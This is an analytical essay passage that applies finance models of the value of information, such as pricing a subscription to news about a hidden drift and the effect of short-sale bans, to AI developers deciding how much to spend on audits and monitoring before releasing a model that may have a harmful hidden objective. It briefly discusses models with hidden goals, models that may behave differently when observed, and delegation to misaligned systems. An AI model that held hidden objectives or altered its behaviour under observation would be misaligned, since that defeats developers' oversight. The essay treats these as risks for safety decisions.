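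The price is an average over every path Y might take, and a particular piece of news can leave a trader worse off than she believed she was. Papanicolaou notes that full information improves an investor's prospects on average but not necessarily in every case. Suppose halfway through the example the trader estimates Y at 0.05, so she expects the share to grow at a rate of 0.1 and values her remaining chance to trade at about 5.9. If she then learns that Y is -0.05, the share has no expected growth, and her remaining chance to trade is worth only about 2.2, even with news of Y for the rest of the period. She is still better off knowing, because otherwise she would have held a large position for no expected gain.

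### When to start paying

So far the trader has had to decide at time 0. Jaimungal and Shi next let her subscribe at any moment, provided she keeps the subscription until T. The agency announces in advance a fee rate c(t), the amount it charges per unit of time, which may change over the period. As before, the rate cannot depend on Y, because the quoted fee would then reveal information about Y.

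The average rate that corresponds to the price in the last subsection is

c average = (σy/(4γσz)) × tanh(σy T/σz)

or 4.82 in the example. But the news is not equally valuable throughout the period. The indifference rate is the fee schedule that leaves her equally well off whenever she subscribes, or if she never does:

indifference rate = c average - (σy/(4γσz)) × sinh(σy(T - 2t)/σz) / cosh(σy T/σz)

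where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (e^u - e^(-u))/2. At time 0 the second term equals the average rate, so the indifference rate is zero. At T/2 the second term is zero. At T it equals the average rate with the opposite sign, so the indifference rate is twice the average.

| Time | Typical error in the estimate of Y | Updating weight | Indifference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.92 | 3.26 |
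| 0.5 | 0.062 | 1.52 | 4.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.067 | 1.81 | 6.38 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 1.93 | 9.64 |

The rate starts at zero because the trader already knows Y at time 0, and it rises as her estimate gets worse. Her uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the typical error barely changes in the last quarter of the period while the rate rises by half. Rearranging the formula reveals the other cause:

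indifference rate = P(t)/(2γσz²) × cosh(σy(T - t)/σz) × cosh(σy t/σz) / cosh(σy T/σz)

The first factor is proportional to her uncertainty. The remaining factor is the same one by which the trader without the news reduces her position, because she dislikes uncertainty about later opportunities. A subscriber in the middle of the period is about to learn how good her opportunities are, and this will affect her profits for some time. She dislikes that gamble, so she values the news less. Near the end, the news has little time left to affect her profits, so the reduction disappears.

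To choose when to subscribe, she compares the total fee from each possible starting time until T with the total value of the news over the same interval. Suppose the agency charges the constant average rate. Before T/2 this is more than the news is worth to her, and after T/2 it is less, so she waits until T/2. In the example, she pays 2.41 for the second half of the period. The news is worth 3.33 to her over that half, so waiting leaves her better off by

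(1/8γ) × (1 - 1/cosh(σy T/σz)) ≈ 0.92

(This last formula is not in their paper.) The agency could have charged her 4.82 at time 0 if she had to decide then, but it earns only half as much when it charges the same rate and lets her wait.

She cannot cancel, so a low initial fee may not attract her if a high one follows. She never subscribes if, for every possible starting time, the total fee from then on exceeds the total value.

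There can be more than one best time to subscribe. In an example by Jaimungal and Shi, the agency's fee is higher than the indifference rate until time 0.2 and lower after time 0.8. Between those times the fee equals the indifference rate, so each further moment of news costs what it is worth. Subscribing at any time from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore equally good, and better than subscribing earlier or later.

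The delay depends partly on the assumption that the trader knows Y at the start. A developer who has just trained a model doesn't have that knowledge. The same equations can price the news for a trader whose uncertainty is already at its ceiling at time 0, a case that Jaimungal and Shi do not consider. The indifference rate then starts at 5.09 instead of zero and rises to 10, and the price for the whole period is 6.23 instead of 4.82. If the agency charged her a constant rate of 6.23, she would still wait until about time 0.65 to buy, because the indifference rate stays close to 5 for much of the period and rises steeply only near the end.

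The best time to buy information depends heavily on how long it stays useful. In Liang and colleagues' model, the drift, or rate of growth, is constant, so what the investor learns about it early helps her for the rest of the period. When the marginal cost of precision rises steadily, she buys the most information at the start and gradually reduces her purchases to zero at the end. In Jaimungal and Shi's model, what a subscriber learns today is soon out of date, and someone who subscribes tomorrow catches up at once.

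### Why she can choose the time in advance

Jaimungal and Shi find, "somewhat surprisingly" in their words, that the trader can do no better than to choose a subscription date at time 0 and keep to it. They allow her to use any rule that relies only on prices she has already seen, such as subscribing sooner if prices move strangely or her estimate changes a lot, and later if little happens.

As time passes, the trader learns only two things she did not know at the start: her wealth and her estimate of Y. Neither affects what the subscription is worth to her from then on. Wealth has no effect because her utility is exponential. The estimate has no effect because she has already adjusted her position to it and the news is valuable only for correcting her error, which is also why the prior mean dropped out of the single trade. The likely size of that error, measured by P, does matter, but she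 can calculate P's path at time 0 because the size of a prediction error affects her estimate and not her uncertainty.

The proof uses the same idea. Suppose that at time t the trader plans to subscribe at some later time u. Her expected utility then equals her expected utility from never subscribing, multiplied by a factor that depends on u and the fees but not on her wealth, the share price or her estimate. The best u is therefore the same whatever those three turn out to be, so she gains nothing by postponing the choice of u.

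Control engineers found similar results much earlier. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a controller that steers a system and chooses at each stage which of several sensors to use. If the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed, the controller can schedule all its measurements before the system starts running, because the variance of the estimate depends on which sensors it uses but not on their readings or on how it steers. At the last stage at which it chooses a sensor, it picks the cheapest, because no later action will use the reading.

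Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Control with Costly Measurements*, consider a controller that pays a fixed amount each time it measures the exact state of a linear system with Gaussian noise. Between measurements it relies on a forecast, whose error grows predictably. They prove that the best policy is to measure at regular intervals, regardless of the measured values. The interval depends on the cost of a measurement and the properties of the system. They trace this line of work to Harold Kushner, who studied a controller that could take only a limited number of measurements.

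In Liang and colleagues' model, the investor can also plan her purchases in advance, even though she chooses how much to buy at every moment. If the cost is proportional to the amount of precision she buys, and there is a maximum she can buy at each moment, she buys the maximum until the variance of her error falls to a threshold, then stops for good on a date she can calculate at the start. Liang and colleagues describe this as a kind of separation, in which she first plans her information purchases from the variance alone and then trades on her estimate.

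### What the results assume

Every quantity in the model other than Y and the share price is known. If the trader were unsure of σy, several large prediction errors in a row would suggest that Y was wandering faster than she thought. She would then be more uncertain about Y and willing to pay more, so the best time to subscribe would depend on the errors she saw.

The shocks must also be normally distributed, and Y must move in the simple way described above. A hidden state that can only be "sound" or "harmful" does not fit these assumptions, because uncertainty about it is greatest when the two are equally likely and shrinks as the evidence favours either one. The best time to buy then depends on the current belief. Even for a share, a drift that wanders without limit is a simplification, and Jaimungal and Shi suggest that later work consider a drift that tends to return to its average.

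With exponential utility, the decision doesn't depend on the buyer's wealth. With logarithmic utility, as in the previous section, the most a buyer should pay is a fraction of her wealth, so if the fee were a fixed sum, a trader who had been lucky would subscribe sooner than one who had lost money. Liang and colleagues extend their approach to power utility, under which a richer investor takes larger risks, but they have to assume that the cost of information rises in proportion to the investor's wealth, which they concede is somewhat counterintuitive.

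The trading assumptions from the single-trade case still hold, and the trader can now also adjust her position continuously at no cost. The news would be worth less to her if she could not act on it at once or could hold only a few shares. She must also know the fee schedule in advance and stay subscribed until T. If she could cancel and restart, the indifference rate would no longer be the right comparison, because she could subscribe for an instant to learn Y exactly, rely on prices until her error had grown again, and then repeat, at very little total cost.

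The agency has to be honest and exact. A subscriber in the model takes the reported value of Y as true and bases a large position on it, so a false report could cost her far more than the fee. With honest reports, the difference between the actual and the expected price change is pure noise. A persistent pattern in that difference would therefore eventually expose a false report, but she could lose a lot of money first.

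Finally, Y has to follow the same path whether or not anyone is watching it. This assumption is reasonable for a share's growth rate when the trader is small, but less so for the hidden state of something that can react to being observed.

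## From a trader's position to a developer's decision

An AI developer deciding whether to release a model resembles Jaimungal and Shi's trader. It stands to gain or lose from something it cannot observe, it picks up some evidence for free, and it can pay for more. The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows:

| Trader | Developer |
|---|---|
| The share's hidden drift | The model's hidden objective, if it has one |
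| Share prices, which anyone can see | The model's ordinary behaviour |
| Number of shares held | Scale of deployment |
| Agency that sells the value of the drift | Auditor, or the team that runs a monitor |
| Subscription fee | Compute, staff time and delay |
| Noise in the share price | Everything else that makes a release go well or badly |

The analogy is inexact in several ways. A model's objective is easier to treat as either sound or harmful than as a number. It also usually stays the same until the developer trains the model further, so evidence about it stays useful for longer than evidence about the drift.

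The free evidence also differs. The trader can calculate in advance how much she will learn from prices, while the developer doesn't know how much ordinary behaviour will reveal about a hidden objective, and it may be very little. This tends to make an audit more valuable, but it also makes that value harder to calculate.

The agency also sells the trader information that isn't in her data, whereas a developer already holds every number in the model's network. An audit mostly adds computation and judgement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a related result about explanations of a model's predictions. An explanation that software derives from the model's inputs and outputs cannot help an ideal decision maker who already has both, because she could have worked out everything in it herself. Taken literally, the pricing theory then implies that an ideal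 developer should pay nothing for an audit of its own model. The theory is usable only if we treat the audit's result as new information because the developer could not have extracted it unaided.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish a signal's best-case value from its effect on real people's decisions, which can be much smaller. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. The prices below assume that the developer makes perfect use of an audit's result, so they are upper limits.

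### Bad news without short selling

A trader who learns that a share will fall can sell borrowed shares, and she makes more the further the price falls. If a developer learns that a model is harmful, it can only hold the model back or, in some cases, repair it. A repaired model earns the developer at most what a sound model would have earned, however harmful the original was.

To see how much this matters, suppose the trader in the single trade may not sell short. (The calculation is not in Jaimungal and Shi.) Let the share have no expected gain, so that μ + y = 0, and let the variance of the hidden state be four times that of the noise, as before. Without the news she holds nothing. With it, she buys (μ + Y)/(γσZ²) shares if μ + Y is positive and still holds nothing if it is negative. In the earlier derivation, the news multiplied her expected utility by 1/√5. Now this happens only in the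 favourable half of cases, and in the other half the factor is 1:

½ × 1/√5 + ½ ≈ 0.724

Setting exp(γC) × 0.724 equal to 1 gives a price of 0.32/γ, less than half the price of 0.80/γ when she can sell short. The ban on short selling makes half of all possible news useless to her, and since she has to pay before she hears the news, the purchase is also more of a gamble.

For any other expected gain m = μ + y, write S for σY² + σZ² and Φ for the normal distribution function. The factor is then

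F = Φ(-m/σY) + (σZ/√S) × exp(-m²/(2S)) × Φ(m × σZ/(σY × √S))

and the price is -(ln F)/γ if m is negative, or -(ln F + m²/(2S))/γ if it is not. With γ = 0.1, the prices are:

| Expected gain, in standard deviations of Y | Price with short selling | Price without |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 8.05 | 0.06 |
| -1 | 8.05 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 8.05 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.05 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 7.40 |

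The row for 0.5 is the single-trade example, where the price falls from 8.05 to 5.04. The prior mean dropped out of the original formula because the trader could move away from her starting position in either direction. With the ban, that position matters. If she expects a large gain, she already plans to buy many shares, and bad news is useful because it lets her cancel most of the purchase. If she expects a loss, she plans to hold nothing, and most news would not change that.

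Under the ban, the price is still inversely proportional to risk aversion, γ, because the trader can still choose how many shares to buy.

*Short-sale Constraints, Information Acquisition, and Asset Prices* (Nezafat and Wang, 2013) studies a similar investor, who has exponential utility and chooses how precise a signal to buy. Nezafat and Wang prove that she never buys more information under a ban on short selling than without one. In their numerical results, the reduction is largest when the expected return is low, because she is then most likely to want to sell short. Roughly 70% of mutual funds have contracts that forbid short selling. Nezafat and Wang suggest that investors under a ban may choose not to look for bad news at all, which would weaken the market's ability to discipline managers. A later version, *Short-sale constraints, information acquisition, and asset prices* (Nezafat,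 Schroder and Wang, 2017), uses the same mechanism to help explain why bans on short selling in the 2007-2009 financial crisis failed to calm markets or support prices.

Nezafat and Wang find that as the expected return rises, an investor under a ban first buys more information and then less, whereas the prices in the table above keep rising. The results differ because Nezafat and Wang subtract the cost of information from the investor's utility, and under exponential utility an investor with good prospects has little utility left to gain. If they subtracted the cost from her wealth, as Jaimungal and Shi do, the later fall in her purchases would disappear.

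A developer is like a fund that cannot sell short. If it was planning to release a model, it can benefit from bad news about the model by cancelling the release, but if it was already planning to hold the model back, only good news is worth paying for.

### Deploying or holding back

Developers sometimes hold models back. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company had also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". In November, Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about releasing their companies' strongest models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). One of Anthropic's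 risk reports includes a "risk-benefit determination". The example below is a very simple one with invented numbers.

Suppose a developer gains 100 by deploying a sound model, loses 900 by deploying one with a harmful hidden objective, and gets 0 by holding the model back. The 900 includes only losses that the developer counts as its own. It puts the chance of a harmful objective at 5%. If it is risk-neutral and has no further evidence, deploying is worth

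0.95 × 100 - 0.05 × 900 = 50

so it deploys. It would be indifferent at a 10% chance of harm, where the expected gain and loss are both 90.

Now suppose the developer can buy an audit with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and will hold back any model that the audit flags. It then gains 100 if the model is sound and passes, and loses 900 if the model is harmful and the audit misses it:

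0.95 × 0.95 × 100 - 0.05 × 0.20 × 900 = 81.25

The audit is therefore worth 31.25. It saves 36 in expected losses from harmful models and loses 4.75 in expected gains from sound models it wrongly flags. Perfect information would be worth 45, because the developer would earn 100 in 95% of cases and never lose anything.

By Bayes' rule, a flagged model has about a 46% chance of being harmful. It is more likely to be sound, but the developer should hold it back because deploying it would lose 357 on average. A model that passes still has a 1.1% chance of being harmful.

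The payoff of 0 for holding back is a simplification, because the developer may keep using the model internally, where a harmful objective could still do damage. If holding back is also risky, the audit is worth less, because a flag protects the developer from only part of the loss.

### How the price depends on the prior

The developer's prior belief has a large effect on the price. Let p be the chance of a harmful objective before the audit. Below 10%, the developer would deploy without an audit, and the audit's value is

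0.80 × 900 × p - 0.05 × 100 × (1 - p) = 725p - 5

Above 10%, the developer would hold back without an audit. The audit is then useful because it allows some models to be deployed, and its value is

0.95 × 100 × (1 - p) - 0.20 × 900 × p = 95 - 275p

When either formula gives a negative number, the developer should ignore the audit and its value is zero.

| Prior chance of harm | Value of the audit | Value of perfect information |
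|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 9.5 | 18 |
| 5% | 31.25 | 45 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 90 |
| 20% | 40 | 80 |
| 30% | 12.5 | 70 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 |

The audit is worth something only if the prior is between about 0.7% and 34.5%. Below that range, the developer would deploy even a flagged model, because the chance of a false alarm would be too high, given the stakes, to justify holding it back. Above that range, the developer would hold back even a model that passed. If the audit costs 20, it is worth buying only if the prior is between 3.4% and 27.3%.

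The value is highest at a prior of 10%, where the developer is indifferent between deploying and holding back. The audit's value as a share of the value of perfect information also peaks there, at 75%, compared with 69% at a prior of 5% and 50% at 20%. Bickel proves that the same pattern holds for a choice between two actions when the uncertainty is normally distributed and the decision maker has exponential utility.

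Doctors have used this kind of calculation since Pauker and Kassirer's work in 1980. Holding a model back corresponds to treating a patient, which helps if the disease is present and does harm if it is not. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives general formulas for the lowest and highest chance of disease at which a test should affect treatment. With the numbers above, they produce the same 0.7% and 34.5%.

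Their review also suggests that people may not act at the threshold they would calculate. For one form of tuberculosis, expected-utility calculations put the threshold for treatment at about a 2-3% chance of disease, but most doctors say they would not treat a patient whose chance was below 20-50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating.

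A developer might be just as reluctant to hold back a profitable model. If it held back a model only when the chance of harm exceeded 50%, it would deploy even the flagged model, which has a 46% chance of being harmful, and the audit would be worth nothing. Guo and colleagues use a 50% threshold in a small simulated audit, in which an AI judge decides whether a language model learned from toxic comments. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so missing a bad model lowers its score no more than accusing a good one. This scoring is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it is a poor model of a release decision with a possible loss of 900.

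The right threshold depends on the size of the loss, which the developer can only estimate. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing signals across all possible thresholds. If one signal is at least as good at every threshold, it is the better choice whatever the payoffs are, but often neither signal is. For example, suppose a second audit detects only 60% of harmful models but has a false alarm rate of 1%. With a prior of 5% and a loss of 900, it is worth about 26, less than the first audit's 31. If the loss is 100, the second audit is worth about 2 and the first is worth nothing.

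### Why risk aversion raises the price and then destroys it

So far the developer has been risk-neutral. If it has exponential utility instead, deploying without an audit scores

-(0.95 × e^(-100γ) + 0.05 × e^(900γ))

and holding back scores -1. If it buys the audit and deploys only models that pass, its score before the fee is

-(0.9025 × e^(-100γ) + 0.01 × e^(900γ) + 0.0875)

The three terms are for a sound model that passes, a harmful model that passes, and a flagged model. Setting this score, with the fee included, equal to the better of the two scores without the audit gives the indifference price. The table also shows the highest chance of harm at which the developer would still deploy:

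| γ | Highest acceptable chance of harm | Choice without the audit | Price of the audit | Price of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Deploy | 31 | 45 |
| 0.001 | 6.1% | Deploy | 56 | 77 |
| 0.002 | 3.5% | Hold back | 60 | 94 |
| 0.003 | 1.8% | Hold back | 33 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 0.9% | Hold back | 0 | 94 |

At first, the price rises with risk aversion. A developer with γ = 0.001 would still deploy without an audit, but it is much more worried about losing 900. The audit works like insurance by reducing the chance of that loss from 5% to 1%, so a more cautious developer pays more for it.

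The price peaks at about 70, when γ is about 0.0014 and the developer is indifferent between deploying and holding back. A more cautious developer would hold back if there were no audit, so it has no loss to insure against. The audit offers it a chance to gain 100 with a small risk of losing 900, and the more cautious it is, the less it will pay for this.

Once γ reaches 0.004, the developer accepts no more than a 0.9% chance of harm. A model that passes the audit still has a 1.1% chance of being harmful, so the developer holds it back, just as it would a model that fails. Since no result would change its decision, the audit is worth nothing. This level of caution is not extreme, as the bettor in the first section had γ = 0.01, more than twice as high.

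Perfect information doesn't lose its value in the same way, because it leaves no chance of missing a harmful model. A very cautious developer therefore has little use for this audit but would pay almost 94 for one that never makes mistakes.

The pattern agrees with more general results in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information in Two-Action Decision Problems*, which compares people deciding whether to accept an uncertain investment. Among those who would accept it without information, the more risk-averse pay more for perfect information, though not necessarily for partial information. Among those who would reject it, the more risk-averse pay less for either.

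*Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* (Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for perfect medical tests. When a disease is rare, patients would go untreated without a test, so the test improves the worst outcome by getting the sick treated. Risk-averse patients value this highly. When the disease is common, patients would accept treatment anyway, so the test improves only the best outcome, by sparing healthy patients the side effects. Risk-averse patients value the test less in this case because it widens the gap between good and bad outcomes.

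Bleichrodt and colleagues also consider a broader measure of value that includes the benefit of no longer being uncertain. By that measure, a test is always worth more to a more risk-averse patient. Relief from uncertainty may matter to someone waiting for a diagnosis, but it gives a developer little reason to use compute on an audit whose result it would ignore.

Here, doubling γ from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the price slightly, and doubling it again reduces the price to zero. In the single trade, doubling γ always halved the price. The trader responds to greater risk aversion by holding fewer shares, while the developer in this example has to deploy fully or not at all.

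### When the finance formula survives

Suppose the developer can instead deploy at any scale up to full scale, with gains and losses shrinking in proportion. At a tenth of full scale, it would gain 10 or lose 90. The best scale is then inversely proportional to γ, up to the limit of full scale. It is 0.00075/γ without the audit and 0.0023/γ for a model that passes. For any γ above about 0.0023, the developer wants less than full scale even after a pass, and the price of the audit is 0.103/γ. The trader's rule then holds exactly, even though the model can only be sound or harmful.

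| γ | Price if deployment is all or nothing | Price if any scale is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 56 | 53 |
| 0.002 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.003 | 33 | 34 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 13 |

Being able to start small makes the audit slightly less valuable to a mildly cautious developer, which can limit its risk that way without an audit. It makes the audit much more valuable to a very cautious developer, which would now release on a modest scale after a pass, when before it would not have released at all.

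This depends on harm being proportional to scale. That is plausible for a model that gives some users bad advice, but much less plausible for one that could do most of its damage with a single opportunity. Releasing such a model to a tenth of the users would reduce the gain by 90% but might hardly reduce the expected loss, so the decision would again be close to all or nothing.

The full formula, in which the price depends only on γ and a ratio of variances, also requires the payoff to be roughly normally distributed. In the example, it is far from normal. Deploying has a mean payoff of 50 and a standard deviation of about 218. A normal gamble with the same mean and standard deviation would be worth +2.5 to a developer with γ = 0.002. The actual gamble is worth about -39, because it concentrates the risk in a rare, very large loss. A developer that used the normal formula would release a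 model that it should hold back.

The noise that remains after the audit also has to affect the whole deployment at once, as a fall in the share price affects every share the trader holds. If a model's errors were independent across users, they would largely average out in a big deployment. A developer that knew the average effect would then have little reason to limit the deployment's scale, and the formula for the best position would no longer apply.

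Finally, the developer has to expect a large enough benefit that it would rarely want a negative position. In the earlier table, the ban on short selling reduced the price by only about 8% when the expected gain was two standard deviations above zero. The formula might therefore be a fair guide for a developer deciding how widely to release an assistant that is almost certainly useful, if the main uncertainty is how useful. It is a poor guide to how much to pay for evidence about a hidden objective that is unlikely but disastrous.

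### Trusting a model that is only partly aligned

The risk-neutral developer in the example deploys a model that it believes has a 5% chance of being harmful, and after an audit it deploys one with a 1.1% chance. It doesn't need to be certain that the model is sound in either case. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when someone should let an AI system make decisions for her if she is unsure about both its beliefs and its goals. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its goals match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options it has access to.

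They show that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the system shares her goals, she must trust its beliefs completely, so that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect the same. If its goals may differ, she must come to agree with its preferences between acts once she learns what it believes and wants. For a particular kind of decision, however, an expert with somewhat different goals may still do better than she would.

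In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains -5, 3 or 8 with equal chance, or leave it closed and get 0. She would open it and earn 2 on average. She could instead delegate the choice to Bob, who first learns one of the two values that the box does not contain, but who values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. They conclude that Alice should not delegate. Recalculating the example in expected money shows that the decision is close. Alice would earn 2.33 on average if Bob shared her goals, but his different goals reduce this to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she would earn by herself.

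In another example, the box contains -400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it closed. Bob can again rule out one value. His utility is the square root of the amount of money, with a minus sign for losses, so a loss of 400 is only four times as bad to him as a gain of 25 is good. Herrmann and colleagues find that Alice should delegate to him even if he charges $50. Their conclusion depends on a score that also counts losses avoided and gains missed, and it does not hold if value is measured in expected money, as in the audit example. Bob's choices earn Alice only about $23 on average before the fee, so that is the most she should pay him. The general argument still holds, because she does better with a misaligned expert who charges $20 than she does alone. Bob's information would be worth about $29 to Alice if she had it herself, so his different goals cost her about $6.

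Reach can matter even when the expert knows no more than Alice. In a third example, Bob has the same beliefs and goals as Alice but can choose from two additional kinds of box, both with good contents. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice could rationally delegate even to someone who wanted to harm her, if the worst of his options were better than the best of hers. Reach can also make delegation much more dangerous if the system has options far worse than any of hers.

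The tasks a developer gives a model therefore matter as much as the model's chance of being harmful. Suppose the developer can restrict a model to work where it gains 30 if the model is sound and loses 20 if the model is harmful. It should then use the model as long as the chance of harm is below 60%, so even the flagged model, at 46%, is worth using. The audit still matters because the developer needs it to decide which models to restrict and which to release fully.

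The framework assumes that the system has stable beliefs and goals and acts on them consistently, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true of neural networks. The developer must also assign probabilities to the system's possible goals, and audits can supply only some of the evidence needed. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision could learn from the results when to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the best policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A developer can learn from mistakes that each lose 20, but a single loss of 900 wipes out the gains from nine successful releases.

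## How much monitoring to buy, and when to buy more

The audit in the previous section had a fixed quality and price, so the developer only had to decide whether to buy it. In practice, a developer can choose among several tools, run any of them for longer, or run more than one. To decide how much to spend, it needs to know which signals are better than others and how quickly their value grows as it buys more.

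### Ranking signals

Suppose one audit detects 80% of harmful models and falsely flags 5% of sound ones, as before, while another detects 70% and falsely flags 10%. The first is worth at least as much to every developer, whatever its prior and payoffs, so no developer should pay more for the second. A developer that has the first can imitate the second by ignoring 14% of the flags and adding a flag to 6% of the clear results, both at random, which gives exactly 70% and 10%.

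Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proves the converse. If no amount of added noise turns the first signal into the second, then some decision maker, with some prior and some payoffs, would prefer the second. With only two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, here missed harmful models and false alarms.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this sense. The first audit in the previous section detects 80% of harmful models and falsely flags 5% of sound ones, while the other detects 60% and falsely flags 1%. A developer with the first audit could reduce false alarms to 1% by ignoring four in five flags at random, but this would cut detection to 16%. A developer with the other audit could raise detection to 80% by flagging at random half the models it clears, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 50%. Neither audit can be made to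 match the other's detection and false alarm rates in this way, so the choice depends on the stakes. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes a less demanding order for robust decisions, in which one signal ranks above another if and only if the second is a linear transformation of the first. This order agrees with Blackwell's wherever Blackwell's ranks two signals, and it also ranks some pairs that Blackwell's does not.

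A developer still can't tell from a ranking how much more the better signal is worth. It has to work that out from its own prior and payoffs.

### Why a little information can be worthless

In the example, the developer initially puts the chance that the model is harmful at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and holds the model back if the odds of harm are above 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Unless this ratio is above 19/9, or about 2.1, the developer deploys even a flagged model and the audit is worthless. The audit with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a ratio of 16.

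Consider a range of audits, each of which gives the right answer with the same probability q for harmful and sound models alike. At q = 50%, the audit is a coin toss. Holding back flagged models changes the developer's expected payoff by

0.05 × q × 900 - 0.95 × (1 - q) × 100 = 140q - 95

This is negative until q reaches about 68%, so an audit less accurate than that is worth nothing. Each percentage point of accuracy above that adds 1.4, so an audit that is right 70% of the time is worth 3, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 17.

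Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that this pattern extends beyond choices between two actions. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends their theorem. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. Radner and Stiglitz assume that there are finitely many states and results, that the probability of each result changes smoothly as θ rises from zero, and that the best decision after each result moves continuously away from a₀, the single decision that was best with no information. Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero.

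The reason is easiest to see when everything is smooth. Near θ = 0, the decision maker does almost the same thing whatever she hears, so the marginal value is

Σ over states of P(state) × U(a₀, state) × [ Σ over results of the rate of change of P(result | state) ]

In each state the probabilities of the results add up to one, so their rates of change add up to zero, and the whole expression is zero. Her small adjustments to her decision also gain almost nothing, because a₀ was already the best choice and the payoff barely changes near a maximum.

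If the information is ever worth having, its marginal value must therefore rise before it can fall. According to Chade and Schlee, Radner and Stiglitz concluded that buyers do not purchase small quantities of information, that demand jumps as its price falls, and that people tend to specialise in producing it.

Chade and Schlee also show how the result can fail. It can fail when a decision maker is indifferent between two actions before seeing any evidence, because even weak evidence can then determine her choice. At a prior of 10%, where the developer is indifferent, an audit that is right with probability q is worth 180q - 90, so each percentage point of accuracy above 50% is worth 1.8. The result can also fail when evidence is rare but conclusive. Suppose a search has only a 1% chance of finding proof that a harmful model is harmful, and never flags a sound one. Even with a detection rate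 this close to zero, the search is worth 0.45, a hundredth of the value of perfect information.

Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units of θ doesn't remove the problem, because the cost has to be restated in the new units too. If the first unit of information has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, it is a bad purchase whatever the units. The problem depends on how quickly the signal improves as spending rises, and on this they concede that "we know precious little about how to choose functional forms".

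*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the signal alone under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value for any decision maker. It also shows that if the condition fails, the marginal value is positive for some set of payoffs.

A buyer who can design the signal is better off. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move the decision maker's belief, for example by the expected fall in entropy. If she gets the most useful signal of each size, the value of information never has increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. If she gets the least useful signal of each size, small amounts are worthless at almost every prior.

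The proof's use of mixed signals suggests a way to spend a small budget. A developer that can afford only a tenth of an audit per model could pick one model in ten at random and audit it properly, which is worth 3.125 per model in the example. It could instead run a weak check on every model, but that might never change a decision.

### Buying until the next unit is not worth its cost

The usual rule for spending is to continue until the value of one more unit falls to its cost. With information, a developer also has to check that the total value exceeds the total cost, because the first units may be worth less than they cost.

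Suppose the developer can pay for readings of a model's transcripts, each of which produces a suspicion score. The scores have a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and harmful models, but the average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher if the model is harmful. The readings are independent. With the payoffs and the 5% prior from the example, their values are:

| Number of readings | Total value | Approximate value of one more |
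|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.15 |
| 145 | 30.5 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 34.9 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 42.1 | 0.02 |

A single reading is worth less than 0.001 because it almost never moves the chance of harm from 5% to 10%. If each reading costs 0.10, the developer should buy about 145, for a net gain of about 16. If each costs 0.35, the developer should buy none, because the quantity given by the marginal rule, about 25 readings, would cost 8.75 and be worth only 8.0. When the price falls below about 0.32, the best quantity jumps from zero to about 30. A developer that cancels the programme because a handful of readings never changed a decision has tested too few to tell whether a larger number would be worth buying.

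In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) find that the marginal value of another independent signal eventually falls exponentially in problems with finitely many states and actions. When signals are cheap, the number a buyer wants therefore grows only logarithmically as the price falls, so a large price cut increases purchases only modestly. Moscarini and Smith also find that the marginal value is eventually higher for lower-quality signals, presumably because these leave more to learn.

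Returns to monitoring eventually diminish, but not necessarily from the start. Chade and Schlee construct a problem with a quadratic payoff in which each additional normally distributed observation is worth more than the one before, without limit. Their example requires payoffs with no upper bound, and the developer's payoffs of 100, 0 and -900 are bounded. But they argue that no general theorem is likely to guarantee diminishing returns from the start.

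### A second audit and a third

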